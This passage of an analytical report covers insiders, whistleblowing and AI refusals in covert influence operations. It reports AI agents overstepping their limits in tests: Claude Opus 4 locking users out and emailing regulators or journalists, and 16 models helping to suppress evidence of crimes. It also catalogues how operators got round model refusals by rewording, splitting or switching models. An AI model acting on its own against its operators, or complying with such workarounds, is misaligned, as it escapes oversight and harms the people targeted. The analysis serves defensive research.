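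Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, studied more than 5,000 False Claims Act suits filed between 1994 and 2012. They used three appeals court decisions that made suing more rewarding in some parts of the country than in others. After the decisions, courts in the affected regions received 6.9% more suits. The Justice Department spent 36.5% longer investigating them, and more of them ended in settlements, which suggests that the extra suits had substance.

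Employers retaliated in 79% of these cases, almost the same rate as in the smaller study. They fired more than a third of the whistleblowers and harassed about 16%. But the lasting damage was smaller than the retaliation rate suggests. Dey and colleagues could follow the careers of 89 whistleblowers online. On average, they found a new job in about a year, and 52% found one at least as good as the old one.

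*How Costly is Whistleblowing?* estimated that, over the long term, whistleblowers' income was about $6,500 a year lower than that of similar colleagues. It measured income indirectly, using the median for each person's neighborhood. The expected reward was about $140,000, enough to cover such a loss for more than 21 years. The losses fell mainly on rank-and-file employees. According to a summary of the study, middle and upper managers did not appear to suffer substantial costs.

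Under the decision rule, rR roughly offsets pC for the average American who sues under this law, so a modest amount of conscience or anger could be enough to make that person come forward. The amounts also vary enormously around the $140,000 average. The three whistleblowers in the earlier study whose suits had settled received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

Such programs are widely used, but their awards are unpredictable. Whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 suits in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. The SEC's program pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records awards to 48 people and denials to 275, so about one claimant in seven succeeded. Awards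 totaled just over $60 million, down from $255 million in 2024 and $600 million in 2023, according to Whistleblower Network News.

Legal protection without a financial reward may do less to encourage insiders to speak. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made it harder for companies to punish employees who report fraud, but the share of frauds that employees revealed fell afterward from 18% to 13%. The number of cases is small, so the drop could be due to chance. Dyck and colleagues suggest that job protection helps little if an employee's colleagues stop speaking to them, and doesn't help at all if the company goes bankrupt.

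### How threats silence reports

If a sponsor's threat to punish leakers works, the sponsor rarely has to carry it out. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models this with a wrongdoer, a monitor who knows about the wrongdoing, and an authority who can intervene but depends on the monitor's reports. The wrongdoer can threaten to retaliate if the authority intervenes.

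An authority that responds too eagerly to reports can end up receiving none. If an inspector visits an office only after a complaint, the boss knows from the visit that someone complained, and can threaten in advance to punish whoever could have done it. Insiders expect this and keep quiet.

The solution is to make a visit weaker evidence that someone complained. Suppose that an employee complains in 2% of offices, and that the inspector visits 40% of those offices and 20% of the others. Out of 10,000 offices, 80 get a visit after a complaint and 1,960 get one without. A boss who sees the inspector arrive can infer only a 4% chance that anyone complained. The drawback is that the inspector ignores most of the real complaints and spends most visits on offices where nobody has reported anything.

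In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) later tested the value of deniability in a phone survey about harassment at a large garment manufacturer in Bangladesh. The survey system recorded a random share of answers as complaints, whatever the worker had said, so any worker whose answer appeared as a complaint could blame the system. Compared with ordinary questioning, reports of physical harassment rose by 288% (from only 1.5%), of sexual harassment by 269% (from only 1.8%) and of threatening behavior by 46% (from only 9.9%).

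Leaking files can protect an employee better than talking to a reporter. An article that quotes an employee proves that an employee talked, but leaked files can have several possible sources. If an employee leaked the files of i-Soon, the Chinese hacking contractor, that person had some cover because there were other suspects.

### When 333 people become five

Suppose an operation that employed 333 people replaces all but five of them with AI agents. If a story then appears that any insider could have leaked, and the sponsor has no other clue, its chance of guessing the source is one in five, up from one in 333.

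The table shows how this changes pC, the expected cost of retaliation, for two invented values of C. The lower value, $100,000, might represent losing a job and having to move. The higher value, $5 million, might represent a risk of prison or violence. The United States offers rewards of up to $10 million for information on foreign election interference. The last column shows what chance of receiving the full $10 million would exactly offset the expected cost.

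| Cost if identified | Insiders | Expected cost | Chance of the reward that offsets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 333 | $300 | 1 in 33,300 |
| $100,000 | 5 | $20,000 | 1 in 500 |
| $5 million | 333 | $15,000 | 1 in 666 |
| $5 million | 5 | $1 million | 1 in 10 |

In practice, the difference is probably less than 67-fold. Only a few people in a large staff know the sponsor's name or can open the accounts, so a leak of those facts leaves about as few suspects as it would in the small team. A commenter who describes a particular shift or manager also reveals details that can help identify them. A sponsor willing to punish everyone doesn't have to identify the leaker, and it is easier to punish five people than 333.

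In the Bangladeshi experiment, which surveyed workers about their managers, removing labels showing each worker's team did not significantly increase reporting. Being one of many possible sources may therefore reassure people less than being able to deny having said anything. However, workers answering a survey are in a different position from employees considering a call to a reporter.

Buying silence costs much less when AI agents replace most of the staff. A loyalty payment of $10,000 a year, on the condition that the secret holds, costs $3.33 million a year for 333 people and $50,000 for five. At the wages in Musser's model, $10,000 would nearly double a troll farm worker's annual pay, so few sponsors could have offered it to everyone on the larger staff. A sponsor who could afford the $3.33 million could pay each of the five $666,000 a year.

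The closest evidence on such payments concerns stock options, which become valuable if a company's share price rises. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, found that companies gave ordinary employees more options while they were misreporting their finances. *CFO* puts the average at 2.49% of all shares, compared with 1.62% at similar companies that weren't misreporting. Among the companies that misreported, those that granted more options were more likely to avoid whistleblowing allegations.

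Options may work well as hush money because everyone who holds them loses money when the fraud comes out, even a whistleblower who is never identified. A payment that stops when an influence operation collapses would have the same effect. But Sloan (2016), discussing the options study, calls the evidence "largely circumstantial". A company inflating its share price has other reasons to pay people in shares, and employees who are getting rich may not be looking for fraud.

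The sponsor can also choose who stays. Suppose nine in ten of the original staff each have a one in 10,000 chance of leaking each year, and the rest are indiscreet enough to raise the average to one in 1,000. Choosing five of the discreet staff instead of five at random would cut the chance of a leak in a year from 0.5% to 0.05%. Managers would have to know who was discreet. The IRA's ideology tests did not stop Savchuk or Marat Burkhard from being hired, though a sponsor who needs only five people can rely on relatives and old colleagues.

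Each of those five bears more of the guilt. Someone who directed the agents and handled the money can't plausibly claim to have been a minor figure, as a commenter who wrote 135 comments a shift could. Guilt also reduces the reward for reporting, and the SEC cut four awards in 2025 because the whistleblowers had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it.

However, guilt keeps people quiet only while nobody is investigating. Fear of liability was the most common of the three motives that Dyck and colleagues counted among named whistleblowers. Once prosecutors start asking questions, each of the five has a reason to cooperate before the others do, and in a team that small, any one member's testimony could convict the rest.

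A member of a small team is also more likely to be able to prove who paid for the operation, so both r and R are higher. Sponsors can respond by telling even these people less. *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes Zheng and Nan's model of how managers react to rewards for whistleblowers. In their model, moderate rewards encourage reporting, but if rewards are too large, managers stop telling workers about problems, which the workers then can't report or fix. Keeping workers ignorant makes the work worse in an ordinary company. AI agents reduce this problem for a sponsor, because an agent can have the information a worker would have needed.

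The 328 people who lost their jobs no longer have a salary to protect, and many will be angry. An unhappy employee was apparently behind the GoLaxy leak, and a mass layoff would create many such grievances at once, a problem that operations using AI from the start don't have. The risk should be greatest in the first year or two, before memories fade and the operation changes its accounts and methods. A careful sponsor might spread out the dismissals or pay severance, but severance of $10,000 each would cost $3.28 million, about as much as a year of loyalty payments to the original staff.

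### What the law offers an insider

Savchuk's labor claim let her take the IRA to court without proving anything about propaganda. According to Global Voices, the company's lawyer accepted her claims at a hearing in June 2015, but its representatives also argued that she had never been fired and could come back to work. Such a claim brings in little money, and the employee has to give up anonymity.

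The largest rewards come from Rewards for Justice, a US State Department program that offers up to $10 million for information on foreign interference in American elections. The Record's *State Department offers up to $10 million for info* quotes a definition of interference that includes "covert, fraudulent, deceptive, or unlawful acts" meant to influence voters. The definition can cover "certain influence, disinformation, and bot farm campaigns", according to HSToday. The department named the IRA and Yevgeny Prigozhin in a July 2022 offer (CNN, 2022) and the Russian media organization Rybar in an October 2024 offer (Fortune, 2024). A December 2025 offer concerned Shahid Shushtari, an Iranian cyber unit that ran an operation during the 2020 election, according to Iran International's *US offers reward for information on two Iran-linked cyber actors*.

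At Savchuk's salary of $777 a month, a commenter would need more than 1,000 years to earn $10 million, so even a one in 1,000 chance of the reward would be worth more than a year's pay. The program also tries to lower p and C. It accepts anonymous tips, as USIP's *U.S. Reward for Information on Election Hacking* describes, and in a cybercrime case in July 2026 the Justice Department announced that the reward could include relocation.

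RUSI's *Foreign Election Interference*, a commentary from a British defense research institute, called the election bounty unusual but "not necessarily unworkable" when the United States introduced it in 2020. From 1984 until then, Rewards for Justice had paid more than $150 million to over 100 people, according to HSToday. Those payments are a poor guide to r for a troll farm employee, because nearly all of them must have been for other kinds of information.

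This program does not pay for information about a purely domestic American operation, or about one aimed at Kenya, Malaysia or Moldova unless it also touches an American election. Mollman (2026), in *Trump offers $1M for election fraud convictions week before midterms*, reported that in October 2026 President Trump offered $1 million to anyone whose report of voter fraud leads to an arrest and conviction, but that he did not explain who would pay. The offer followed a separate $25 million program for exposing fraud in federal programs. Neither covers deceiving voters with fake accounts, because that is not voter fraud or fraud against a federal program.

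Employees of US government contractors have some legal protection. Federal law bars contractors from punishing staff who tell Congress, an inspector general or certain other officials about illegal conduct or gross waste connected with a federal contract. It doesn't protect those who go to the press. The False Claims Act could also apply to a propaganda contractor, but only if the contractor cheated the government, for example by billing it for readers who didn't exist. An employee who objected only to deceiving the public would have no claim under that law.

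Staff at AI companies may notice that a customer is running an influence operation, or that their employer is ignoring one. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, protects some whistleblowers at the largest AI developers. It covers only staff whose job is to deal with serious safety risks, and they must be reporting either a violation of the act itself or a catastrophic danger, such as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An ordinary influence operation would not qualify. An older California law is more useful here because it protects employees who report any legal violation to the government.

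The European Union's whistleblower directive covers more people, including contractors, subcontractors' staff and former employees. It applies to reports about listed areas of EU law, such as data protection, and since August 2026 to breaches of the AI Act. It might therefore protect an employee of LKM Company, the French agency behind the fake news sites, for reporting the misuse of personal data but not for reporting that the journalists were fake. Dey and colleagues note that the directive doesn't require member states to offer rewards.

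These laws do little for an official in Mashhad or Zhanggong, a freelancer who never had a contract, or a local activist who has worked out where the money comes from.

### From corporate fraud to state propaganda

The corporate findings apply best to private contractors in countries with independent courts. Employees of these contractors face roughly the same retaliation as other whistleblowers, and can find other work. Lee's research, described by Chicago Booth, found that state laws rewarding whistleblowers cut companies' probability of accounting fraud by about 7%. Contractors might similarly turn down covert work if they thought employees could profit from reporting it, but the work would first have to be illegal.

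Reward programs are harder to copy. The False Claims Act and SEC programs pay whistleblowers from money collected from offenders, and an American court can't easily collect from the Russian presidential administration. In one 2025 case, a whistleblower gave the SEC valuable help but had received nothing when the SEC issued its order, because the agency hadn't collected any money. Programs funded from a government's budget, such as Rewards for Justice, avoid this problem.

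Rewards may also matter less than the corporate evidence suggests. At least seven former IRA employees talked to reporters, and none is known to have received a reward. Some were angry or ashamed, and others were journalists who wanted a story. A reward might still have persuaded colleagues to talk who cared less or had more valuable evidence, such as the accountants.

C differs most. The corporate studies measured lost jobs, harassment and lower incomes in a country where the government wanted the information. When a state runs the propaganda, the police work for the sponsor, as i-Soon's employees saw when Chinese police came to investigate the leak. An official who sells the secret to a foreign government may also be committing treason at home, a risk that American studies of lost wages can't measure.

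## Refusal and objection by staff and by AI models

An insider who disagrees with an operation can argue against an order, refuse it, carry it out badly or quit without telling outsiders.

Staff objections don't seem to have changed what the Internet Research Agency (IRA) did. Most employees took the money and met their quotas, and some followed even the instruction to blame Boris Nemtsov for his own murder. Others did the work badly, commenting on articles they hadn't read. Marat Mindiyarov, Marat Burkhard and Vitaly Bespalov left within months. In their accounts to reporters, people left one at a time, and no group refused an order together.

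### Officials who objected to the Pentagon's vaccine campaign

Unlike the commenters in St. Petersburg, senior American diplomats had the standing to argue, but they failed to stop a covert campaign by their own country's military. Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) describes how the US military began using fake accounts in 2020 to turn Filipinos against Chinese medical aid. The posts attacked Chinese face masks, test kits and Sinovac, the first COVID-19 vaccine available in the Philippines. In Central Asia and the Middle East, other accounts claimed that China's vaccines contained pork gelatin, which Sinovac denied.

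At least six senior State Department officials responsible for Southeast Asia objected on Zoom calls with the Pentagon, arguing that a health crisis was the wrong time to spread fear or anger. "We're stooping lower than the Chinese and we should not be doing that," one of them told Reuters.

A few years earlier, the diplomats' objection might have been enough to stop the operation. In peacetime, the Pentagon had needed embassy officials' approval to run a psychological operation in a country. But in 2019 Defense Secretary Mark Esper signed a secret order that let commanders bypass the State Department, even if diplomats objected, when they acted against China or Russia.

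| When | Who objected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2020 | At least six senior State Department officials | The Pentagon overruled them |
| Summer 2020 | Facebook executives, whose staff had easily spotted the fake accounts | The Pentagon promised to stop its COVID-19 propaganda, but the campaign continued |
| Early 2021 | Facebook executives again, in a meeting with President Biden's new National Security Council | By spring the council had ordered the military to stop all anti-vaccine messaging |
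| 2022 | Stanford University researchers, who publicly identified some of the accounts | The Pentagon stepped up an internal review that it had begun in late 2021 |

The White House order ended the campaign, but not immediately. Reuters found anti-vaccine posts from as late as April 2021 and other deceptive posts about COVID-19 from that summer. The order came only after an outside company had complained to officials who had authority over the military and disagreed with the campaign. One of these officials told Reuters that the new administration was pro-vaccine and feared the posts would make people in developing countries hesitant to get vaccinated.

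Soldiers and contractors in Tampa, Florida, ran the accounts. Reuters does not mention any refusals among them, though someone may have quietly declined the work. A senior officer involved in the program said the team had not considered public health: "We were looking at how we could drag China through the mud."

Careless work may have restrained the campaign more than anyone's moral objections did. A Pentagon audit found that the main contractor, General Dynamics IT, had not done enough to hide where the accounts came from. Facebook might not have complained if the contractor had hidden their origin better.

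AI agents would not have replaced the diplomats, the Facebook executives or the White House officials, because none of them carried out the campaign. But agents might have replaced some of the people who could later describe its accounts. Reuters found at least 300 of those accounts on X by matching them to descriptions from former military officials.

Those witnesses spoke late, and the public did not learn about the anti-vaccine campaign until June 2024, three years after it ended. By then the Pentagon had withdrawn parts of Esper's order and again required commanders to work closely with American diplomats. But it did not disown the campaign, according to *Pentagon Stands by Secret Anti-Vaccination Disinformation Campaign in Philippines After Reuters Report* (2024). In February 2024, General Dynamics IT had won a $493 million contract to keep providing covert influence services to the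 military.

### Does a sponsor need its staff's consent?

Rulers need many people's cooperation, which limits their power, and AI could remove this limit by doing those people's jobs. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, warns that a few leaders could seize power this way.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a slower process. It argues that states and economies have served people partly because they needed people's work, taxes and cooperation. As AI replaces human labor, institutions lose that reason to serve people, even if nobody plots to take power.

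One reply is that AI agents remove a check that barely existed, because a troll farm, unlike an army, can easily replace people who refuse. St. Petersburg has more than five million people. If just 1% of them were willing to write comments for the IRA, the company could choose from over 50,000 candidates for several hundred jobs.

A sponsor can usually replace ordinary commenters who refuse, but people with scarce skills are harder to replace. Thousands of people may be able to write praise of the president in Russian, but only a few can pass for a Persian-speaking activist among that activist's friends. If those few refuse, the plan may fail. Models are especially useful for this kind of work, so using them may remove the few refusals that mattered.

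Willingness also depends on the task. Someone who is happy to write patriotic comments may balk at inventing a crime and blaming it on a real person. Staff could therefore limit the worst of what an operation publishes, even if the operation continues. The Nemtsov order suggests that staff at the IRA did little to limit it, but staff elsewhere may do more.

### How often people and models obey dishonest instructions

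*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared people and models that received the same kind of dishonest instructions. The experiments used a standard test of honesty, in which participants see ten rolls of a die and report the results. They earn one cent for reporting a 1, two cents for a 2, and so on, so they can earn more by lying.

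In the main experiment, 390 people wrote two sets of instructions for doing the reporting on their behalf, one for a person and one for an AI model. Another 975 people and the language model GPT-4 then received instructions. The researchers paid the 975 people for following their instructions, so anyone who refused to cheat lost money.

Both people and GPT-4 nearly always obeyed instructions to be honest. When told to report the maximum every time, GPT-4 usually obeyed, but about half of the people refused. The gap remained when the researchers swapped the instructions meant for people with those meant for models, so differences in wording did not cause it.

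Köbis and colleagues then tested three more models. They also ran a second version of the experiment, in which people earned money by sorting numbers and had to declare their income. A 35% tax on the declared amount went to the Red Cross, so cheating took money from a charity.

| Who received fully dishonest instructions | Share who obeyed |
|---|---|
| People, across the two experiments | About 25% to 40% |
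| Four models, tax experiment | About 60% |
| Four models, die-roll experiment | About 95% |

In the die-roll experiment, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each obeyed 98% of the time. Llama 3.3, the only open-weight model of the four, obeyed 79% of the time. An open-weight model can therefore be less obedient than closed models when released, though its users can retrain it to obey more often.

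The researchers also tested warnings. An explicit ban on misreporting the die rolls had more effect than a general reminder that dishonesty is unfair, and it worked best at the end of the user's message. A ban placed there is unlikely to help against influence operations, because the user is the operator, who has no reason to add it. The developer can put a warning in the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message), but warnings there had less effect in this experiment.

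Using a machine can also make the person giving the orders less honest. In a separate experiment, 95% of people who reported their own die rolls were honest. The share fell to about 75% among those who wrote explicit rules for a simple program, and to about 50% among those who chose examples for it to learn from. Only about 15% were honest when they could set a dial anywhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", which let them profit from cheating without having to describe it.

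A sponsor could do something similar by telling AI agents to maximize engagement and leaving them to work out that invented scandals attract it. The IRA's managers, by contrast, had to tell a person exactly which lie to spread. But in the die-roll experiment, people who wrote their instructions in ordinary language asked GPT-4 for no more cheating than they asked of a person. In the tax experiment they asked models for slightly more, telling them to declare an average of 82.9% of income, compared with 85.0% for people.

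### What the experiments imply for a troll farm

The human refusal rate would probably be lower in a real troll farm. The participants were strangers who could lose only a few cents by refusing, while an IRA employee could lose a salary as high as some professors'. IRA staff had also applied for the job, and managers had tested their political views.

Even a high refusal rate would not stop a determined recruiter. If only 25% to 40% of people accepted dishonest work, a sponsor who needed 333 writers would have to ask about 830 to 1,330 people. This would make recruiting more expensive and leave about 500 to 1,000 people who had turned down the work, and those who had learned what it involved could tell a reporter. When an AI model refuses, the sponsor does not face this risk of exposure by people who declined.

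The models in the study are now old, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with newer ones. The closest recent test is *I must delete the evidence* (2026), which told 16 models, acting as agents for a company, to help suppress evidence of crimes for the sake of the company's authority and profits. Most chose to help, very often reasoning explicitly that they were covering up a crime. Four models resisted consistently. The study identifies frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI as resistant, but cautions that they may have recognized the scenario because it resembled a published Anthropic experiment.

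*DeflectBench* (2026) tested something closer to propaganda by asking four models to write arguments that contained deliberate fallacies. The models from Anthropic and OpenAI refused most requests, while the other two almost never refused. The first two also tended to refuse the same requests, with a correlation of 0.68 between their refusal rates (1 would be a perfect match). If one of them refuses an operator's request, the other is therefore likely to refuse it too, but the operator can use a third model.

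When the two more reluctant models did comply, about half the time they used a different fallacy from the one requested. An operator would have to check for such errors, as a manager has to check a careless writer's work.

Anthropic's *election safeguards update* (2026) reports tests of the company's own models in simulated conversations that followed the tactics of influence operations step by step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 94% of the time. The rates were close to 100% on a test of individual election-related requests, some harmful and some legitimate, so operations that unfold over several messages seem harder for the models to handle. Anthropic reports that a later model, Sonnet 5, tends to raise concerns earlier in a conversation, for example by asking what a requested item will be used for before starting work.

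A 94% success rate is less reassuring against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of getting through, an operator would have a better than even chance of succeeding within 12 attempts. If the chance were 10%, seven attempts would be enough. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses one version of a request will often refuse a similar one. The developer may also notice the attempts and ban the account, although the man in Bangladesh had 29 accounts.

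### Refusals in real operations

In mid-October 2025 a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who soon became prime minister. She had criticized the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of China. According to OpenAI, the plan had six parts:

- posting and amplifying negative comments about her;
- sending Japanese politicians complaints from fake email accounts that posed as foreign residents;
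- stirring up anger about the cost of living;
- accusing her of far-right leanings;
- directing anger at American tariffs; and
- spreading positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

ChatGPT refused to give advice on the plan. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report covered the first five parts of the plan but left out Inner Mongolia. It also claimed that the operation had asked Japanese influencers for support. OpenAI found the campaign's hashtag and cartoons on several platforms and concluded that the operators had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

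The refusal delayed the campaign by two weeks at most, and perhaps not at all. The operators had other staff and ran Chinese models such as DeepSeek on their own computers. The campaign did badly, but for other reasons. The user reported that platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. Its YouTube videos had single-digit views, and its most popular cartoon on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108 views.

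ChatGPT also seems to have edited the report on the campaign it had declined to plan. An employee who had refused to plan the campaign would have recognized it in the report two weeks later, but a model that starts a new conversation may have no record of its refusal. The operator can therefore divide an objectionable project into pieces that look harmless on their own.

Other operators got around refusals in several ways. The table also includes surveillance and espionage cases, because Anthropic describes those refusals in more detail.

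| What the model refused | What the operator did or got anyway |
|---|---|
| Claude would not name real people in the Central African Republic as militants, which could have led security forces to act against them | Attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead |
| ChatGPT would not write personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as "Teacher Li" | Got other content, including comments about American data centers |
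| Claude would not produce a weekly report on suppressing unrest in China | Changed the prompt and got guidance that named ten private citizens to put under "control" |
| Claude would not help with covert interrogation or create fake personas on a large scale for an operation against Uyghurs in Syria | Got recruitment messages and live translation |
| Claude would not carry out explicit profiling and propaganda requests from two Iranian security units | Got much of the surveillance software the units wanted |

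The Central African refusal may have mattered most, because in a country with an armed conflict, a broadcast that names someone as a militant could get that person arrested or killed. If an accusation from an unnamed source doesn't identify anyone, it is still propaganda, but it is less dangerous. But the operator could have added the names by hand, and Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone did.

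The Iranian case shows a different weakness, which is that a model may not be able to tell what its work is for. A request to fix a browser extension may look like ordinary programming, unlike a request to profile a dissident. A programmer in the same office would probably know what the extension was for. A model can also help with only part of a request. In a case OpenAI describes, ChatGPT was asked to propose a system for monitoring "key persons" online, and it gave general advice on storing data but no ideas for collecting it.

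Sometimes a model objects without refusing, and the operator overrules it. In one of the Russian state-media cases, Claude marked claims as unverified, and the operator told it to remove the warnings and present everything as confirmed. A human editor overruled in this way would still have known that the newsroom was publishing unsupported claims.

These cases probably make refusals look less effective than they are. AI companies report on operators who persisted, because persistence leaves more evidence. Someone who gave up after one refusal would be hard to tell apart from a curious student. But operators who are refused may have other options. Most of the campaigns in the New York Times report ran on open-weight models whose safeguards the operators had switched off.

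### How a model's refusal differs from a person's

A developer can train a model to refuse a certain kind of request, and every customer who uses that model then gets a similar response. Troll farm employees were not this consistent. At the Internet Research Agency (IRA), one commenter might have quit over the Nemtsov order while another carried it out.

A model's consistency also helps the sponsor, because wording that gets it to comply once will probably work ten thousand more times. A manager who persuades one reluctant writer still has to persuade the others, and each may object to something different.

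A model's behavior is not entirely consistent either. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" in the Chinese security cases. In one case Claude first refused and then complied, and in another it complied throughout many sessions.

The most important difference between staff and models may be who decides what they refuse to do. A sponsor does not choose its employees' consciences, but a developer chooses what its model will refuse, and that developer may share the sponsor's aims or have to obey the sponsor's laws. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) argues that authoritarian control of information carries over into the safeguards of language models. The study tests this by sending Chinese-developed models requests in English and Chinese about lawful, nonviolent political activity. A model with such safeguards might help a government attack its critics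 but refuse to help the critics respond. People also grow up under censorship, but a government cannot change every employee's conscience the way a software update can change what a model refuses.

People can also resist in secret. Burkhard hid his pro-Western views from his managers, and an employee who waters down a post may never have to admit it. When a model refuses openly, the operator knows right away to try something else. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic asks it to be transparent when it declines a task and not to hand over deliberately poor work while pretending to do its best. That makes Claude more trustworthy for honest customers, but it rules out a kind of resistance that troll-farm employees could use without getting fired.

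| | A person refuses | A model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The individual | Mainly the developer |
| How consistent it is | Varies from one person to the next | Similar for every user of the same model, but not perfectly reliable |
| How the sponsor gets around it | Persuades, threatens or replaces the person | Rewords the request, divides it up or switches models |
| Effect on others | May encourage colleagues to refuse | None on other conversations, unless the developer acts |
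| What remains afterward | A witness | A record on the developer's servers, or none the sponsor can't delete if the model runs privately |

A person who refuses to take part can also warn others or object jointly with colleagues. Mindiyarov began warning his friends about the Internet Research Agency when he quit. The six American diplomats were harder to dismiss because they shared an objection, though the Pentagon still overruled them. A model's refusal has a wider effect only if the developer notices it and acts, for example by banning the account or improving the safeguards. The refusal can then affect far more people than one employee's resignation would.

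For most routine propaganda, a well-trained hosted model is probably a stricter check than a troll farm's staff was. ChatGPT refused to plan the Takaichi campaign, while the IRA's employees carried out orders that were at least as bad. But the check works only if the sponsor uses such a model. If a troll farm had replaced every employee who refused, some of the new employees would also have had doubts. A sponsor with an open-weight model can permanently remove the model's refusals.

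### Should models report what they see?

A model that refuses still leaves the secret intact. Some AI models have gone further in tests and reported wrongdoing on their own initiative.

Anthropic published early examples in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes the model's safety tests. Testers put the model in situations where its users were doing something seriously wrong, gave it access to a command line, and told it to take initiative. The model often acted boldly, sometimes locking users out of systems or sending evidence to journalists and the police. In one test it worked for a fictional drug company that had falsified clinical trial results, and it emailed a US regulator.

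Agrawal and colleagues studied this behavior more systematically in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025). They gave models ordinary office tasks and files that revealed misconduct, then recorded whether the models contacted outsiders without permission. How often they did so varied widely between model families. Models reported misconduct more often if their instructions encouraged them to act morally, and less often if the task was complex or came with more tools and a detailed workflow.

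Those results suggest that models would rarely report a real influence operation, because its operator writes the instructions and has no reason to encourage moral behavior. An agentic pipeline also gives each agent a specific task and a set procedure, both of which made reporting less likely.

The main argument for letting models report is that they could replace the human witnesses lost when AI agents take over the staff's work. An influence operation with five insiders may keep its secret for a long time, but its AI agents read the instructions, write the posts and often see the results. They don't depend on a salary and have no families a sponsor could threaten. If one agent in a thousand reported what it saw, an operation that ran a thousand agents would be about as exposed as a troll farm whose employees talked freely to outsiders.

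But a model usually has only part of the context. A novelist, a researcher who studies propaganda and a troll-farm manager might all ask for the same fake news story. An employee could ask colleagues or look around the office, while a model often has only the text it is given. Someone could also feed it false evidence to get an innocent rival investigated.

Even a small error rate would produce many false reports. Suppose that one in 100,000 conversations belongs to an influence operation, and that a model reports 90% of those and 0.1% of the rest. In 10 million conversations, it would correctly report 90 and wrongly report about 10,000. An investigator would have to read more than 100 reports, on average, to find one real operation, and thousands of people would have their private conversations wrongly sent to the authorities.

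Anthropic takes a position between these arguments in Claude's constitution. It accepts that a model could in principle be justified in reporting severe misconduct to outsiders without permission, once it has exhausted other options. But it tells Claude to basically rule this out for now, because Claude's judgment isn't good enough yet, mistakes could do serious harm, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. Claude may still decline to continue or raise concerns with the people it works for, who in an influence operation are the people running it.

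A model could instead alert its developer, whose investigators could check the evidence before anyone contacted the authorities. This would reduce the harm from false alarms, but customers would still have to accept that the model might report them. It would also push careful sponsors toward privately run open-weight models, whose operators can block any outgoing message.

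## What AI companies, platforms and governments can see instead

Anyone who uses a hosted model to run an influence operation shows part of the work to the company that runs the model. The company's investigators aren't paid by the sponsor, and they can read instructions that a reporter could get only from an insider. Some operators have described their work in detail to ChatGPT and Claude.

### Status reports from the Chinese police

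The ChatGPT user who was refused help against Sanae Takaichi mostly used the model to polish regular status reports on "cyber special operations", meaning covert campaigns against critics of the Communist Party. OpenAI linked the user to Chinese law enforcement. According to one draft, the user's province had 300 operators, and other drafts mentioned similar teams elsewhere. OpenAI concluded only that there were at least hundreds of operators, though 300 in each of mainland China's 31 provincial-level regions would make more than 9,000.

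The reports described thousands of accounts, more than 100 tactics and activity on over 300 foreign platforms. One update recorded more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of them (about 0.3%) had received over 300 shares or comments, a figure that a troll farm commenter would rarely have known.

People who write status reports may exaggerate, so OpenAI looked for traces of the activity online.

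| What the user's reports described | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| A website exposing over 20 dissidents, called a "pro-Japan exhibition hall" | A site with that name in its logo, which OpenAI had linked to a Chinese campaign in 2024 |
| Fake obituaries and gravestone photos of the dissident Jie Lijian | A 2023 report by Voice of America's Chinese service on the same hoax, and an X account that posted an obituary |
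| Fake accounts on Bluesky, a social network, that posed as dissidents | Five accounts impersonating one critic, all created on the same day |
| Operators who posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident | Nothing that could confirm or refute it |

None of the matching content appeared to come from OpenAI's models. According to the reports, the user's colleagues had experimented with the open-weight models DeepSeek and Qwen on their own computers. Although the operation didn't need ChatGPT, one person used it for paperwork, which is how OpenAI learned about the operation.

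In an earlier case, from 2025, Chinese operators used ChatGPT to write performance reviews, including one that described how they had built and run their campaign. KPBS (2025) reports that the network's behavior on social media closely matched that description.

### "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines"

On October 8, 2026, OpenAI described two more operations, one Russian and one Iranian. It named the Russian one "Dark Clark" after Mia Clark, a persona who ran the Social Research Center, the front organization in Latin America. The center claimed to study the Indian diaspora and India's relations with the region. As Mia Clark, the operators hired researchers, paid their salaries and directed their work, according to *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (Lautman, 2026). The center published more than 60 articles, many of them original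 research by employees who apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

Those employees could not have exposed the sponsor, but the operators did. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign content. Darren Linvill told Huo that the "Russian underlings" had wanted a shortcut, "but in this case it helped get them caught".

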